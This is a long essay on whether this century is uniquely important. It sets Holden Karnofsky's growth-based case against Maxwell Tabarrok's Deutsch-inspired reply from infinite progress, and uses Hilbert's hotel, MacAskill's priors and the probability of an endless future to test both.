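# Whether This Century Is Special If Growth Never Ends

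## The claim that this century is the most important, and what it assumes about growth

Some writers think this century may be the most important in history, partly because the world economy is growing too fast for the growth to last. Others think progress could go on forever. If they are right, it is no longer obvious what sets this century apart from later ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has defended the first view in a series of blog posts. The first post, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), argues that people could develop within this century the means to spread through the galaxy, and that what happens now could therefore determine the galaxy's future for tens of billions of years. Maxwell Tabarrok's reply, *The most important century is not unlikely*, draws on *The Beginning of Infinity*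 (2011), in which the physicist David Deutsch defends the second view.

### What growth is, and how new it is

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures how much an economy produces in a year. Economic growth is the yearly rise in GDP, usually adjusted for inflation. *What is Economic Growth?*, on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, uses the example of a big farm where several families grow only crops, so GDP is the year's harvest. The harvest can rise because each person grows more or because more people are growing. A real economy produces far more than crops. Under food alone, Our World in Data's *What is economic growth* lists clean drinking water, spices, pasteurised milk, kitchen utensils, fertiliser and tractors. Growth includes new and better things as well as larger amounts of the old ones, which is important to the question of whether output can rise without using up more matter.

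An economy that grows 2 per cent a year multiplies its output by 1.02 every year and doubles in 35 years. After a century it is about 7.2 times its starting size, after two centuries about 52 times, and after a thousand years about 400 million times. Growth by the same percentage in every equal period is called exponential. It appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor.

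Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth because the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets bigger. Suppose an economy takes 100 years to double, then 50, then 25, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 200 years, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No one expects a real economy to do that, but one could follow such a curve for part of the way.

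In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky treats 2% a year as a reasonable estimate of growth in the richest economies. He checked it against US data, in which annual growth was 2.5% for 2000–2020 and about 2% for the last five of those years. The world economy grows somewhat faster because poorer countries are catching up.

Karnofsky reckons that growth at this pace is a couple of hundred years old, out of thousands of years of civilisation. The economic historian Brad DeLong puts the break at 1870. Before then, he writes in *Slouching Tweetstorm*, the economy changed so slowly that people at the end of a century lived much as people had at its beginning. Strange Loop Canon's review of DeLong's book, *Slouching Towards Utopia*, repeats an estimate that the average living standard rose by barely a third between the birth of Jesus and the start of the eighteenth century. Anything that grows at 2% a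 year gains a third in under fifteen years. The comparison is a little loose, because living standards are measured per person and Karnofsky's 2% is for total output, but the gap between seventeen centuries and fifteen years is large enough that a rough comparison will do.

### Karnofsky's claim

Karnofsky plots the history of the world economy twice, from the same data. His first chart begins in 1950 and shows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which readers naturally extend into the future. The second begins in 5000 BC, and its line steepens until it is almost vertical near the present. He thinks nearly all news and analysis assumes the steady growth shown in the first chart. The second gives reason to doubt that the last few generations are a good guide to the next few thousand years.

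Karnofsky expects science and technology to show the same pattern, though they are harder to measure. He points out that Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery starts in 4 million BC, yet 553 of its 654 pages deal with the years after 1500. He concedes that reference works may favour the recent past, but still believes that the last 500 years or so brought more advances than the several million years before them.

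So growth is close to its historical peak. Karnofsky also argues that it cannot stay there, because at 2% a year the economy would outgrow anything the galaxy's atoms could plausibly support within about 8,200 years. He sees three main ways this growth could stop, and allows for others nobody has thought of.

The first is stagnation. Growth fades as the economy approaches its maximum size, and people are left to argue over how to divide what there is. The second is explosion, in which growth speeds up until the economy doubles every year, or every month, then slows when it reaches the limits of what is possible. Karnofsky thinks this would require technology that can copy human minds or do their work, such as sufficiently advanced AI. The third is collapse, in which a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other catastrophe wipes out humanity or sets civilisation back so far that it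 never regains today's rate of growth.

Karnofsky does not think stagnation is the most likely of the three possibilities, though it is perhaps what most people would guess. His reason is that the long chart shows growth accelerating. When David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to that history and extended it, the curve reached infinity within this century. Karnofsky takes this as a sign that growth may become as fast as possible before it meets its limits.

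If growth must end at some point in the next 8,200 years, we live in a remarkable era but not necessarily a remarkable century, a distinction Karnofsky makes himself. In the opening post he imagines a "conservative" reader who agrees that people will one day settle the galaxy but expects it to take 100,000 years. On a timeline of the galaxy's whole history, the difference between this view and his own is too small to fill a pixel, and both place the present in a tiny and extraordinary stretch of time. But Karnofsky admits that the conservative view carries less urgency for people alive now.

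The growth figures partly support his move from a claim about the era to a claim about this century. The twentieth and twenty-first centuries are the two fastest-growing so far, and he expects this one to remain among the eighty or so fastest of all time, because he thinks growth at today's rate could last no more than 8,200 years. But being one of eighty still distinguishes the era rather than the century. If output rose by 2% a year for eighty centuries, this century's growth would look much like that of the other seventy-nine.

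A slowdown would give the present a stronger claim. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky said that if growth is now slowing and never picks up again, people today live at the tail end of the fastest growth there will ever be. An explosion in growth before 2100 could also make this century the fastest-growing of all, and a collapse could make it the last. Estimates of how likely these outcomes are depend mostly on forecasts of AI. According to Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, a summary of the whole argument, AI that can automate scientific research will more likely than not arrive this century.

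When Karnofsky calls this century important, he means that people living now have the chance to affect huge numbers of people to come. Rapid change alone would not make it important in this sense. Part of his reason is the possibility of lock-in, the permanent fixing of a civilisation's values or institutions. He suggests that whoever directs the first expansion into space might be able to decide who governs the new settlements and what their societies value, in a way that stays stable for billions of years. His claim is therefore that this century may shape the long-run future more than any other. It has a part about growth and a part about influence, and someone could accept either without the other.

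The claim that this century is the most important requires today's growth to be fast compared with growth in the whole of the future. Karnofsky supports this by presuming that there are limits to how advanced technology can become, and he thinks it much more likely than not that people will run out of new insights, innovations and resources. Without such limits, today's growth is still the fastest so far, but later growth could be faster.

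The moral philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar claim long before Karnofsky, in passages collected in MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that "We live during the hinge of history." He explained that the world had never changed as fast as in the last two centuries of discovery, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. He thought humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. Since Parfit was thinking of several centuries, he was describing an era in Karnofsky's terms. MacAskill notes that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. Using his own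 definition of the hinge, MacAskill thinks the claim is quite unlikely to be true.

### Deutsch's picture of unlimited progress

Deutsch, who works at Oxford and helped found quantum computing, denies that progress has an upper limit. He asks at the start of his book whether progress must end, either in catastrophe or in completion, or whether it is unbounded. "The answer is the latter," he writes, in a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2011). A quantity is unbounded if it eventually exceeds every finite level, so one that rises forever towards a ceiling is still bounded. In an endless expansion, knowledge or output grows without bound through infinitely many centuries.

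Freeman Dyson, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, found its message in two of Deutsch's sentences, "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble". Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* excerpts the passages where Deutsch gives his reasons. Problems are inevitable because human knowledge will always be infinitely far from complete. Even the best explanations contain mistakes, including some that nobody today suspects. Deutsch calls this outlook fallibilism, and it rules out a final theory that would need no correction. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch said he did not believe in a final theory of physics and guessed that deeper theories would always reveal deeper problems.

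Deutsch bases his case for solubility on the laws of nature. For any physical change that someone might want, such as curing a disease or living on another planet, either a law of nature forbids it or people could achieve it if they knew how. Deutsch allows no third possibility, since a barrier that held no matter what anyone knew would itself amount to a law of nature. By "soluble" he means only that the right knowledge would solve the problem, not that anyone will find that knowledge in time.

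In his review *The Beginning of Infinity*, Berry (2011) retells a story from the book that shows how Deutsch thinks about resources. In the 1970s, an acquaintance of Deutsch's argued that colour television was a danger to society. The red in the picture came from europium, a rare element, so he expected the world to split into those who could afford a set and those who could not. Engineers then developed other kinds of display, including the liquid crystals in computer screens. The acquaintance had reasoned well enough from what people knew at the time, but he assumed they would never know more. Deutsch calls this prophecy, and he would presumably say the same of a forecast that humanity will run out of ideas.

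Progress of this kind has a beginning. Deutsch argues that most societies have been static because their customs suppressed criticism, so mistakes went uncorrected. Strange Loop Canon's *Gradualist Progress and The Beginning of Infinity* describes most of our species' 50,000 to 200,000 years as a time when people thought, suffered and wanted things, and nothing improved. Deutsch dates the change to the Enlightenment. Dyson complained that this leaves out China and makes human destiny a triumph of parochial British ideas. Berry wondered about medieval Islamic and earlier Indian societies, which made discoveries that Europeans repeated centuries later. These are fair objections to the history, but the argument about growth needs only some starting point in the fairly recent past, and an earlier one, or one less centred on Britain, would work equally well.

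Deutsch writes that progress can be sustained indefinitely, but only by people who keep looking for errors and correcting them, and he warns that it would be a fallacy to expect that problems will always be solved in time to avert disaster. He also writes that if unlimited progress really is going to happen, people now are almost at the very beginning of it, and "we always shall be". He dropped that condition when Horgan asked him to describe his utopia. He rejected the idea of a utopia, said that the world would never be perfected, and added: "We shall always be at the beginning of infinity." At the end of the book's last chapter he writes, "What lies ahead of us is in any case infinity," and says that people can choose whether it will be an infinity of knowledge or ignorance, life or death.

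Karnofsky's figures are for economic output, whereas Deutsch writes about knowledge. People could keep improving their explanations forever whether output grew by 2% a year, by a thousandth of that, or hardly at all. In a passage that Tabarrok quotes, Deutsch expects knowledge to keep growing "exponentially or even faster", but he says little else about the rate. Horgan admires Deutsch's book without accepting its main thesis. In *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, he is persuaded that war and poverty can be solved but still sees limits to science. Deutsch recognises one kind of limit, the laws of physics, and Karnofsky counts the atoms in the galaxy to argue that those laws allow today's growth rate to last only a few thousand more years.

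## The argument that every later century would be just as special

Tabarrok starts with a common reaction to Karnofsky's series, which is to ask how likely it is that we would live at such a special time. If people spread through the galaxy, nearly everyone who ever lives will live after that, and a person picked at random from the whole timeline would probably live billions of years from now. Karnofsky accepts this and calls our situation wild. Tabarrok wants a view that makes our position remarkable but not a fluke, and he takes it from a chapter about a hotel in *The Beginning of Infinity*.

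### The infinity hotel

The German mathematician David Hilbert described the hotel in lectures at Göttingen in 1924–25. It has a room for every positive whole number. In the usual version, as told in the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox*, every room is occupied when a new guest arrives. The manager asks each guest to move up one room, so the guest in room 1 goes to room 2, the guest in room 2 goes to room 3, and so on. This frees room 1, and nobody has to leave because there is no last room.

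This sounds impossible because adding a member to a finite collection always makes it larger. Mathematicians compare infinite collections by pairing off their members. In an example from the Institute for Advanced Study, if everyone in a lecture room has a chair and no chair is empty, there are as many people as chairs, and nobody has to count either. By the same test, there are as many multiples of a trillion as there are odd numbers, because 1 can be paired with one trillion, 3 with two trillion, 5 with three trillion, and so on.

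Tabarrok argues that an infinite set of numbers has no typical member, because the odd numbers can be paired one-to-one with the multiples of a trillion, and that an infinite future would likewise have no typical person. The pairing doesn't quite support this conclusion, since anyone who counts up from 1 will still meet odd numbers far more often than multiples of a trillion. A better reason is that an infinite series has no middle, since any number you pick has finitely many numbers below it and infinitely many above.

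Deutsch adds payments and rubbish disposal to Hilbert's hotel. Each guest pays a dollar a day. The management spends the dollars from rooms 1 to 1,000 on services for room 1, the dollars from rooms 1,001 to 2,000 on services for room 2, and so on. Every guest receives several hundred dollars' worth of service a day for one dollar, and the hotel still makes a profit. Guests get rid of their rubbish by passing it up to the next room, at speeds that keep increasing but always stay finite, until it disappears into a singularity. Everybody would like a low room number, because guests in higher rooms handle more rubbish. The guest in room 3 handles the bags from rooms 1 and 2 as well as her own, while the guest in room 1,000 handles the bags from 999 other rooms.

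In a hotel with infinitely many rooms, the guest in room 10³⁶ (a 1 followed by 36 zeros) has finitely many rooms below her and infinitely many above, just like a guest in a low-numbered room. A low number is therefore less special than it looks. Deutsch concludes that "Every room is at the beginning of infinity," a line Kagach reprints in *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*. Deutsch thinks the unbounded growth of knowledge has the same property, so however much people learn, they will always have infinitely more left to learn.

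The guest in room 10³⁶ is very far from reception. She is "near the beginning" only in the sense that the rooms below hers are a vanishingly small part of the whole hotel.

The argument would not work with a finite hotel, even a very large one. If the hotel had 10⁴⁰ rooms, room 3 and room 10³⁶ would both be in the first hundredth of one per cent, but most guests would live much further up, and the guest in the top room would be at the end. So Tabarrok has to assume that the series of centuries is infinite. That is a strong assumption, because nobody could tell from any record of past growth, however long, whether the growth was endless or would merely last a very long time.

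### The steps of the argument

Tabarrok treats each century of progress as a room in the hotel. He does not number his premises, but his argument needs something like these steps:

1. Progress continues through infinitely many centuries and is unbounded.
2. Every century in such a series is near its beginning.
3. The pace of progress does not fall off.
4. A century's importance depends on its place in the series and on its pace.
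5. So this century is not uniquely important.

He takes step 1 from Deutsch and considers what follows if it is true. He asserts step 2 outright and supports it with the hotel. Step 2 needs only the first half of step 1, since even a civilisation that lasted forever without improving would, at any date, have finitely many centuries behind it and infinitely many ahead. Progress has to be unbounded to rule out a curve that rises forever towards a ceiling.

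Step 3 describes only one of the three futures that Tabarrok considers, and he never states step 4. He comes closest when he says that Karnofsky's claim is mostly about how near we are to the beginning of technological progress, which is a claim about our place in the series. Tabarrok concludes that Karnofsky's case for thinking our position unlikely, and important because of its outsized influence on the future, does not work if progress is infinite and unbounded. That conclusion is partly about influence, so Tabarrok needs step 4, or something like it, to reach it from a claim about place.

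In that form, the conclusion also leaves out step 3, so it applies to any progress that is infinite and unbounded, whether or not it slows down. Tabarrok's own discussion of slow growth shows that this is too broad.

### Three ways for progress to be endless

The three futures are replies to a dilemma that Tabarrok finds in Karnofsky's argument. A hyperbolic curve fits the history of growth well and reaches infinity within several decades. Cold Takes' *most important century* describes a feedback loop that could produce such a curve, in which more resources lead to more ideas, which lead to more resources. In standard growth models, a technology that fully automated innovation would therefore send productivity to infinity this century. Since Karnofsky assumes this cannot literally happen, growth must break off or slow down soon, and this century looks strange even if an infinite history follows.

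One reply is that growth goes on forever but becomes much slower, as in a "simmer" scenario that Tabarrok takes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Tabarrok acknowledges that we would still have to explain why growth in our time was abnormally fast, and that our century, or at least our epoch, would be more important than normal. Yet progress in this future could be infinite and unbounded, and every century in it would be near the beginning, so Steps 1 and 2 can be true while the conclusion is false.

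Another reply is to accept the singularity. Tabarrok argues that infinities are less absurd than they sound, since anyone who moves passes through infinitely many points, and black holes contain singularities. I don't think either comparison helps much, because neither bears on output. A walker covers a finite distance however finely one divides it, whereas the growth model predicts infinite output.

 

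Suppose the singularity happens anyway. Tabarrok imagines emulated brains, which are working copies of human minds on computers, running faster and faster as the date approaches. If the first fifty years of the final century contain as much experience as the next twenty-five, which contain as much as the next twelve and a half, and so on, then the century contains infinitely many such stretches. Each has finitely many before it and infinitely many after it, like the rooms of the infinity hotel.

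Its rooms, however, stand for stretches of experience. Everyone in the final century is near the beginning of all the experience there will be, but there is no endless series of later centuries for which the same is true. Tabarrok grants that this century would still be the most important, in the sense that the last ten kilometres between a black hole's event horizon and its centre are the most important distance. He therefore concedes Karnofsky's conclusion about centuries.

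Deutsch thinks it is a mistake to see the singularity as a discontinuity. In passages that Tabarrok quotes, he discusses a 1993 essay in which the mathematician Vernor Vinge estimated that the future of technology would become impossible to predict within about thirty years. Vinge linked this to the arrival of AI and thought that superhuman minds would then end the human era. Deutsch replies that people can already understand anything that any mind could understand. He says that better technology would let them think faster and remember more without creating a higher kind of mind, and that nobody would feel hurried if everyone could think a million times as fast.

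This is a good answer to the worry that people could not cope with such rapid change, but as Tabarrok notes, it leaves open what happens when growth starts to reach physical limits. It also makes it unclear how to count centuries. For people who think a million times as fast, one calendar century contains a hundred million years of thought, so growth that looks explosive on the calendar could seem steady to them.

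Tabarrok's remaining reply is that the hyperbolic model is wrong and exponential growth can continue forever. Only in this reply does he fully claim that this century is remarkable because it is so near the beginning of an infinite expansion, and that every later century will be remarkable in the same way. He admits that such growth is hard to imagine, but argues that people a thousand years ago could not have imagined what has happened since, and that new knowledge brings new problems that nobody can predict. These are reasons not to rule out endless exponential growth just because we cannot picture it, but they give little reason to expect the percentage rate to hold steady, which step 3 requires.

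Tabarrok also concedes that if technology follows a sigmoid curve, a finite period would contain almost all growth and would probably have a large influence on the future. A sigmoid curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at first, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again as it approaches a ceiling. Progress along it never stops. But if technology could be given a score with a ceiling of 1,000, and the score rose from 10 to 990 in five centuries, the infinitely many centuries afterwards could add no more than 10 points in total.

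Tabarrok sets this case aside because Deutsch says several times that progress is unbounded as well as infinite. But he points out that most of Deutsch's arguments would hold for either kind of progress. People could keep correcting errors forever, and have enormous room for improvement, while the total improvement stayed below some ceiling. Deutsch's reasons for thinking that progress never ends therefore support step 1 less strongly than they first appear to.

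### Five meanings of "special"

Even with steady exponential growth, whether every century is equally special depends on what "special" means. A century could be special because it comes early, changes fast, contains a large share of all change, influences later centuries unusually strongly, or is the first of its kind. Comparing rooms 3 and 10³⁶ is a useful test of these meanings, where each room is a century in which output grows by 2% a year. We are roughly in room 3, since this is the second century of growth counting from DeLong's date of 1870 and the fourth counting from 1700.

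Both rooms are early in the sense the hotel illustrates. But Room 3 is almost 10³⁶ centuries earlier, and the hotel analogy is no reason to ignore that difference if something important depends on it.

Output also becomes about 7.2 times as large in each of the two centuries, so they change equally fast in percentage terms, though the later century adds far more in absolute terms. Both results come from the assumption that the growth rate stays the same, not from the hotel. If growth slowed, room 3 would stand out.

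Both centuries account for a negligible share of all change, because the total is infinite and a single century adds only a finite amount. But in both room 3 and room 10³⁶, about 86% of the growth since the start of the expansion has taken place in the current century. People in either century could truthfully say that most of the growth in history had happened within the last hundred years. Karnofsky's observation that so much of Asimov's chronology covers recent centuries would be just as true of a chronology written in the far future, provided that discoveries kept accumulating at the same percentage rate.

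Two centuries can grow equally fast and have equally many centuries after them, yet differ in influence. Suppose the guest in room 3 can write house rules that bind every room above hers forever. The guest in room 10³⁶ has just as many rooms above her, and her century grows just as fast, but the rules are already fixed. Step 4 implies that the two guests' centuries are equally important, which is plainly wrong. This example applies Karnofsky's idea of lock-in to the hotel, and it shows that someone could accept everything Tabarrok says about infinity and still think that one century matters more than the rest. To rule this out, Tabarrok would have to argue that no century can bind later ones in this way, or that every century can do so equally.

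Every century would share part of the distinction of being first. If Deutsch is right that new problems never run out, people in every century will do things that nobody has done before. But each first happens only once. If people settle another star system in room 3, nobody in room 10³⁶ can be the first to do it. Whether that makes room 3 more important again depends on influence, in this case how much the first settlement affects later ones.

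Whether this century is uniquely important probably shouldn't affect our choices much. A viewer raised the question in the comments on *the most important century the animation*, a video about Karnofsky's series, by asking whether it would matter to our choices if this turned out to be only the seventeenth most important century. People alive now could still affect huge numbers of others, even if people in many later centuries could do the same. Tabarrok seems to agree. He ends by saying that Deutsch and Karnofsky both think it important to promote, guide and prepare for the coming century's changes.

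### Why the beginning is still unique

Tabarrok says that every *subsequent* century will share our distinction. The same claim about earlier centuries would be wrong. Deutsch writes in the introduction to his book that progress has no necessary end but does have a necessary beginning. Before progress began, he says in a passage that Strange Loop Canon quotes, change was so slow that geologists cannot tell artefacts from different eras apart to within 10,000 years.

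If the future is endless, every century has finitely many centuries before it and infinitely many after it. By that measure, someone painting a cave wall 30,000 years ago was as near the beginning as we are. But she lived before sustained growth began, and people in century 10³⁶ will live long after. If they look back over their history, they will find one change unlike any other, when sustained growth replaced stasis. That change can happen only once in an expansion that never ends, so the centuries in which it happened stay unique even if no later century is.

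How many centuries that covers depends on how sudden the change was. Deutsch describes it as a jump. Strange Loop Canon argues that it was gradual, and traces many of the methods of the Scientific Revolution to much earlier work: Euclid's geometry, the systematic observations of Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham, and Bacon's writings on experiment in the 1200s. The telescope, which transformed astronomy, came from craft skills built up over generations. And if scientists had suddenly discovered a universal method, they would probably have applied it to every subject quickly. Instead, scientific methods appeared first in fields such as optics and astronomy, and spread as the tools improved.

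This account of where the methods came from is persuasive, and it makes a single first century harder to identify. But modern growth still had a beginning, because living standards rose by only about 0.017% a year before 1700 and growth then sped up, however gradually, to its modern rate. A curve with a constant percentage growth rate would have no such change.

According to Strange Loop Canon, Deutsch sees places like Athens under Pericles as oases of progress that soon dried up. Athenians might reasonably have thought they were at the start of endless progress. As with Athens, whether the Enlightenment was the start of endless progress or just another oasis depends on what happens afterwards.

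None of this makes the present century unique, since the expansion would have begun before it, whether in the eighteenth century or in 1870. It does support the weaker claim about our era, because a period of a few centuries that includes both the start of the expansion and the present would be unlike any later period of the same length.

### The claim that the present is always the most important time

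In an essay written for a prize in July 2022 and posted on a progress forum, another critic of Karnofsky reaches a conclusion that sounds like Tabarrok's. The critic writes that every century since the Enlightenment has been the most important so far, and that the present is always the most important time because it is all there is. People can act only in the present, and what they do now can change a course that earlier generations seemed to have fixed. The critic also accuses Karnofsky of prophecy, in Deutsch's sense, for assuming that later centuries will not be even more significant than this one.

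The argument that the present matters most because it is when we act does not depend on an infinite future. It would hold if humanity had only ten centuries left, or one. It would also have held for a farmer in the year 900, who could act only in his own time, even though little changed during his life. One reader of the essay called its claim a tautology, saying that if he were asked again in two hundred years, he would answer that the twenty-third century was the most important.

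Karnofsky can accept all of this. He is comparing how much people in different centuries can affect the long-run future, and the answer doesn't depend on when someone asks. The farmer was right to attend to his own century, but people in some other century may have had far more power over what came later. The critic's one point that bears on this comparison is that people in every century have had the chance to affect huge numbers of future people. That is true, but the chance may have been greater in some centuries than in others.

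## Whether it is improbable to find oneself near the beginning

Tabarrok set out to remove the worry that it is improbable to find oneself near the beginning of civilisation. If civilisation lasts N centuries and you are equally likely to find yourself in any of them, the chance that you are in one of the first k is k/N. If it lasts ten billion years, or 100 million centuries, the chance of being in the first hundred is one in a million. Odds that low give people a reason to doubt an account that places them so early.

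In *The most important century is not unlikely*, Tabarrok argues that our position near the beginning is not unlikely if the future is infinite. Whether this argument works depends on what "equally likely" could mean when there is no last century, and on how sure anyone can be that the future is infinite.

### MacAskill's argument from priors

A prior is the probability you give a claim before looking at the evidence. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that we should start with a very small prior for being among the most influential people ever. He relies on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers of your kind. In a population of n people, your prior chance of being among the m who have the most of any quality is then m/n. Someone who knew only that she lived in Scotland would have 100 chances in 5.4 million of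 being one of the country's hundred funniest people.

MacAskill is interested in influence, roughly the expected good a person could do by spending resources directly. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so even with only a billion people per century, ten thousand trillion people are still to come. If people also settled a thousandth of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, the total would be about a trillion trillion. The prior chance of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as dealing three royal flushes in a row from a well-shuffled pack.

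MacAskill ranks people by influence, but the same rule applies if we rank them by date of birth. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If a trillion trillion are still to come, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is about one in ten trillion.

A claim can have a tiny prior probability and still deserve belief. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet people rightly believe the order they see. If the cards are in perfect sequence, though, they suspect that nobody shuffled. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when another explanation that is not wildly improbable would make the apparent evidence likely. For someone who concludes that she lives at the most influential time ever, the other explanation is that she has reasoned badly. People notice the events around them more than distant ones, and people in the past have also thought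 their own time was exceptionally important. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher, who told his ruler that theirs was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

Strong enough evidence could overcome such a low prior. Raising a prior of one in 100 million to a probability of one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. MacAskill says that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a ratio of about three. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of the argument, he put the ratio for our time at 100 or less. He reasoned that people in at least one of the past hundred centuries would have had equally impressive evidence that they lived at the decisive moment. His candidates include the rise of the great religions, the Reformation and the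 world wars.

The calculation is sound if one accepts the prior, which almost entirely determines the result. The prior comes from assuming a vast but finite population in which each person is equally likely to occupy any place.

### When there is no last century

You cannot be equally likely to find yourself in each century of an endless series. If each century had the same probability above zero, enough of them together would have a probability of more than 1. At one in a million each, a million and one centuries would exceed that limit. If each century had a probability of zero, the total would be zero, but it should be 1 because you are certain to be in one of them.

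The proof assumes that the probability of an endless list of separate possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities, a rule that mathematicians call countable additivity. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* (Gunter 2019) illustrates the resulting difficulty with a fishing example. Someone who catches a big fish in an ordinary lake has some reason to think that most fish there are big. If every lake holds infinitely many big fish and infinitely many small ones, she cannot divide the number of big fish by the total, and it is no longer clear what she can infer from her catch. Similarly, in an endless series of centuries, nobody can say which are typical without adding a rule for weighing them.

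One could assume that the series ends, but very late. The physicist J. Richard Gott suggested something like this for estimates of how long things last, with an upper limit of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and equal chances for every tenfold range of durations below it. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, shows that this rule leads to estimates no sensible observer would make. Only five of the five million tenfold ranges up to the limit lie between one year and 100,000 years, so an observer using the rule when East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 would have given the wall a one-in-a-million chance of lasting for a time in that range. A distant end point formally removes infinity, but it puts nearly all the probability on absurdly large numbers.

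A more radical solution is to give up countable additivity and require only that probabilities add up over finite lists. Each century can then have probability zero while the whole series has probability 1. The even-numbered centuries can together have probability one half, and the multiples of a trillion one in a trillion, which matches how often those numbers occur when counting up from 1. But the first 10³⁶ centuries together still have probability zero. So anyone placed at random in an endless series should have been certain beforehand of landing later than she did, whichever century she turns out to be in.

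Suppose Ann and Bo are each placed in a separately chosen random century, with every century in an endless sequence equally likely. Ann learns that she is in century 5,000. The first 5,000 centuries have a combined probability of zero, so she is certain that Bo lives later, as she would be whatever her century. Once Bo learns his own century, he will be certain that Ann lives later, for the same reason. Both can predict this in advance, although they cannot both be right.

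The remaining option is to keep the usual rule and let the probabilities differ. If the first century gets a half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the total is exactly 1. There is then a 99.9% chance of being in the first ten centuries, so one should expect to be early. But suppose the first million centuries share a half equally, the next million share a quarter equally, and so on. The total is still 1, but the chance of being in the first ten centuries falls to one in 200,000. Every such assignment puts at least 99% of the probability in some finite opening stretch. The length of that stretch depends on the probabilities one chooses, and knowing that the future is infinite doesn't help one choose them.

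There may be a better reason to favour early dates when estimating the date of a decisive event. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post that if the possible dates extend indefinitely, their probabilities should shrink with distance instead of staying level up to a more or less arbitrary end point. Extinction and lock-in can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one.

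Ord's model assumes that the event has a fixed chance of happening in each century and that every value of this chance, from zero to one, is equally likely at the start. The event then has a 1/2 probability of coming in the first century, 1/6 in the second, 1/12 in the third and so on, and these fractions add up to 1 over an endless series. After n centuries without the event, the chance of it in the next is 1/(n+2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for the next one. Ord prefers to measure history in lives, and since about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, he gets about one in twenty for the coming century.

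MacAskill replied that the same method would make the first person 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. In a population of three, it gives only a 3/4 chance that one of the three is the most influential person, although one of them must be. The answer also changes if the count starts at the origin of mammals or at the information age. Ord answered that he would not use the method for a quality like strength in a population of known size, but only where the size is radically uncertain or one occurrence excludes others.

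Ord estimates the chance of a decisive event this century, while MacAskill estimates the chance that we are among the most influential people. Neither figure is the probability of living in an early century, but the gap between them shows how much MacAskill's tiny number depends on spreading the probability evenly. The usual rules of probability don't allow an even spread over an endless future.

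### Two ways of being close to the beginning

Tabarrok is right that nobody should be surprised to have a property that everyone has. In an endless series, every century is close to the beginning relative to the whole. This relative closeness is certain in advance, so you learn nothing from finding that your century has it.

A century's absolute closeness to the beginning is its number in the series. Only three centuries have a number of 3 or lower. In a finite series, relative closeness ranks the centuries in the same order, because it divides every century's number by the same N. In an infinite series, relative closeness is the same for every century, while absolute closeness still differs between them.

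Karnofsky's readers were asking about absolute closeness to the beginning, which becomes less likely as the timeline gets longer. The chance of being in the first hundred centuries is one in ten thousand if there are a million centuries and one in a million if there are 100 million, and it approaches zero as the number of centuries grows. Tabarrok is right only if an early position stops being unlikely when the future is infinite.

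He could make the weaker claim that our position is not improbable in any definite sense, because an infinite series has no uniform probability of the usual sort. This is true, but it does not show that our position is "not unlikely". Someone who accepts probabilities that add up only over finite lists would give our position a probability of zero.

He could also point out that people in every century would be equally astonished, since even those in century 10³⁶ should have expected to live later. This would be a good reply if everyone knew for certain that the series of centuries was endless. Our position would then be like one particular order of a shuffled pack of cards, which is immensely improbable but no cause for suspicion. But nobody knows that the series is endless, so another explanation for a low number is that the series is short, as there is nothing odd about being in the third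 century of five.

### When the length of the future is uncertain

One reader of Tabarrok's post objected that there can be no evidence that infinity exists. Even someone who finds this too strong will probably give some credence to several possible futures, and must then combine the probabilities that go with each.

MacAskill's 2019 post at first miscalculated the prior probability of being in the most influential century. He supposed that civilisation had a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, or ten billion centuries. That makes the expected number of centuries at least a million, so he took the prior to be one in a million. Mogensen (2022) explains the mistake in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. If civilisation lasts exactly n centuries, the prior is 1/n. If n is uncertain, the prior is the average of 1/n, weighted by the probability of each n. This average, E(1/N), can be very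 different from 1/E(N), which is 1 divided by the expected number of centuries.

A small chance of a very long future greatly raises the expected length but hardly changes E(1/N), because short futures contribute most to it. If the other 99.99% of the probability in MacAskill's example belongs to a future of 100 centuries, the prior is about one in a hundred, ten thousand times his original figure.

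MacAskill corrected the post in March 2020, limiting his argument to the combined claim that we live at the most influential time and have an enormous future ahead. The prior for that claim is still tiny. Mogensen replies that this is a different claim from Parfit's, who thought our period decisive because humanity might not survive it. On MacAskill's wording, anyone who knew that we lived at the hinge of history would see no urgency in preventing extinction, since the claim already includes our survival. Mogensen calculates that if there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, the chance that we are among the million most influential people still to come is at least ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

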